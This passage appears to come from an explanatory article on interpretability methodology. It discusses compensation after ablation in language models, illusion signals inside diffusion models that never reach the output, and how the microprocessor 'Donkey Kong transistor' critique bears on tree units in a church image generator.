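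Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines also predicted contributions at doses left out of the fitting, accounting for 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. However, they had picked the components because their outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights in the whole network could be quite different. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the tasks and interventions differ too much to tell which estimate is right.

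Both studies concern language models, and Ahmad and colleagues explicitly leave generative tasks open. The point about doses applies to any network because it follows from arithmetic. If a tree unit's activation is 8 on a tree and 3 on a plain wall, setting it to 0 takes it well below its value when no tree is present. Compensation is more likely in diffusion transformers, which add each block's output to a running total as language models do, than in the Progressive GAN, where each layer receives only the previous layer's output.

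The dose experiment would be easy to adapt to the church generator. Researchers would move the tree units in small steps from their usual value on a tree to their usual value on a wall, and record the activity of the units that match trees in later layers. If that activity changed in a straight line, it would mean those later units follow a fixed rule. A sudden rise after some point would mean the later layers respond to the loss.

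### Signals that never reach the picture

So far, ablations have been judged by whether they change the output. But a network can also contain information that doesn't affect its output. Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, looked for signs of optical illusions inside diffusion models. Each of their 35 test images has two regions of the same colour that look different to people because of what surrounds them. They measured how much the activations in the two regions differed in each layer.

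In a diffusion U-Net trained on churches, the difference was concentrated in the middle of the network, where the grid is smallest. Zeroing 140 units in one of the middle layers reduced the difference in the next layer by 43.8%, while zeroing 500 random sets of 140 units reduced it by 4.7% on average. So the chosen units help to produce the illusion signal, at least inside the network. The 43.8% is probably too high, because Ranka and Chopra chose the units using the same images they tested on. When they chose the units using all but one image and tested on that one, the median reduction was 21.8%.

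Next they tried to carry the signal through to the picture by copying activations from an illusion image into a run on a matching image without the illusion. They measured what share of the difference showed up in the pixels, and it was about zero in all four models they tested. In one diffusion transformer, the copied activations strongly disturbed the next block, but that block returned them nearly to normal before passing them on. This resembles self-repair, except that the experimenters added a signal instead of removing one.

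The 140 units evidently do other work, since zeroing the same number of illusion-sensitive units in the following layer changed the reconstructed picture only 9% to 14% less than zeroing random units did. The difference between the two regions does not reach the picture, and that may be a direct result of training. A denoiser learns to recover the true pixel values, and the two regions have the same colour, so passing on the illusion would make its output less accurate.

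A result of "about zero" from 35 images doesn't rule out a small effect. The signal also may not always come from training. One diffusion transformer with random weights showed a slightly stronger effect than the trained one, 0.741 against 0.711 on the researchers' scale.

The experiment still distinguishes between information that researchers can read from a layer and information that the rest of the network uses. Suppose researchers switched off the window units in a bedroom generator and could still predict from the remaining activations where the window had been. Those activations would contain information about the window, but the researchers would have to intervene on them to find out whether the later layers use it to draw anything.

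### The Donkey Kong transistor

The best-known warning about ablation experiments comes from a study of a microprocessor. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles that engineers understand completely. In a simulation, they disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

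Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. For some of these, only one game stopped, so one could claim to have found a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors form simple circuits, such as ones that add two numbers, and one game happens to need a certain circuit to start while the others don't.

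Watching the transistors was no more reliable than disabling them. The activity of several transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none of them was directly connected to it.

By analogy, a tree unit might be no more specific to trees than the transistor is to Donkey Kong. One reply is that the comparison is unfair. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that the chip's design doesn't reserve any transistors for particular programs. The chip existed before the game and has to run any program, whereas training adjusted every weight of the church generator solely to draw churches and their surroundings. That makes units for trees more plausible than transistors for Donkey Kong, but it doesn't prove that tree units exist.

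A better defence is that Bau and colleagues recorded a more specific outcome than Jonas and Kording did. Jonas and Kording recorded only whether a game started, which involves thousands of operations. They concede that disabling transistors could have produced more meaningful results if they could have made the chip perform a single operation over and over. Bau and colleagues recorded which part of the picture changed. Their result is like finding a transistor whose loss removes the barrels from Donkey Kong and leaves the rest of the game running.

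They also chose the tree units before intervening, by how well their activations matched trees, whereas Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor and then picked out the ones with striking effects. An accidental match, like the one between the transistors and the brightness of the screen, gives no reason to expect switching the units off to remove trees.

None of this rules out the leafy-texture explanation. A unit for leafy texture would also match trees, remove them when switched off, and leave the walls intact. It would be the generator's equivalent of the adding circuit, a simple function that trees happen to need. Church pictures with a clipped hedge or ivy on a wall, and others with bare winter trees, would test this explanation. If switching off the units removes the ivy but leaves the bare branches, the units draw leaves rather than whole trees.
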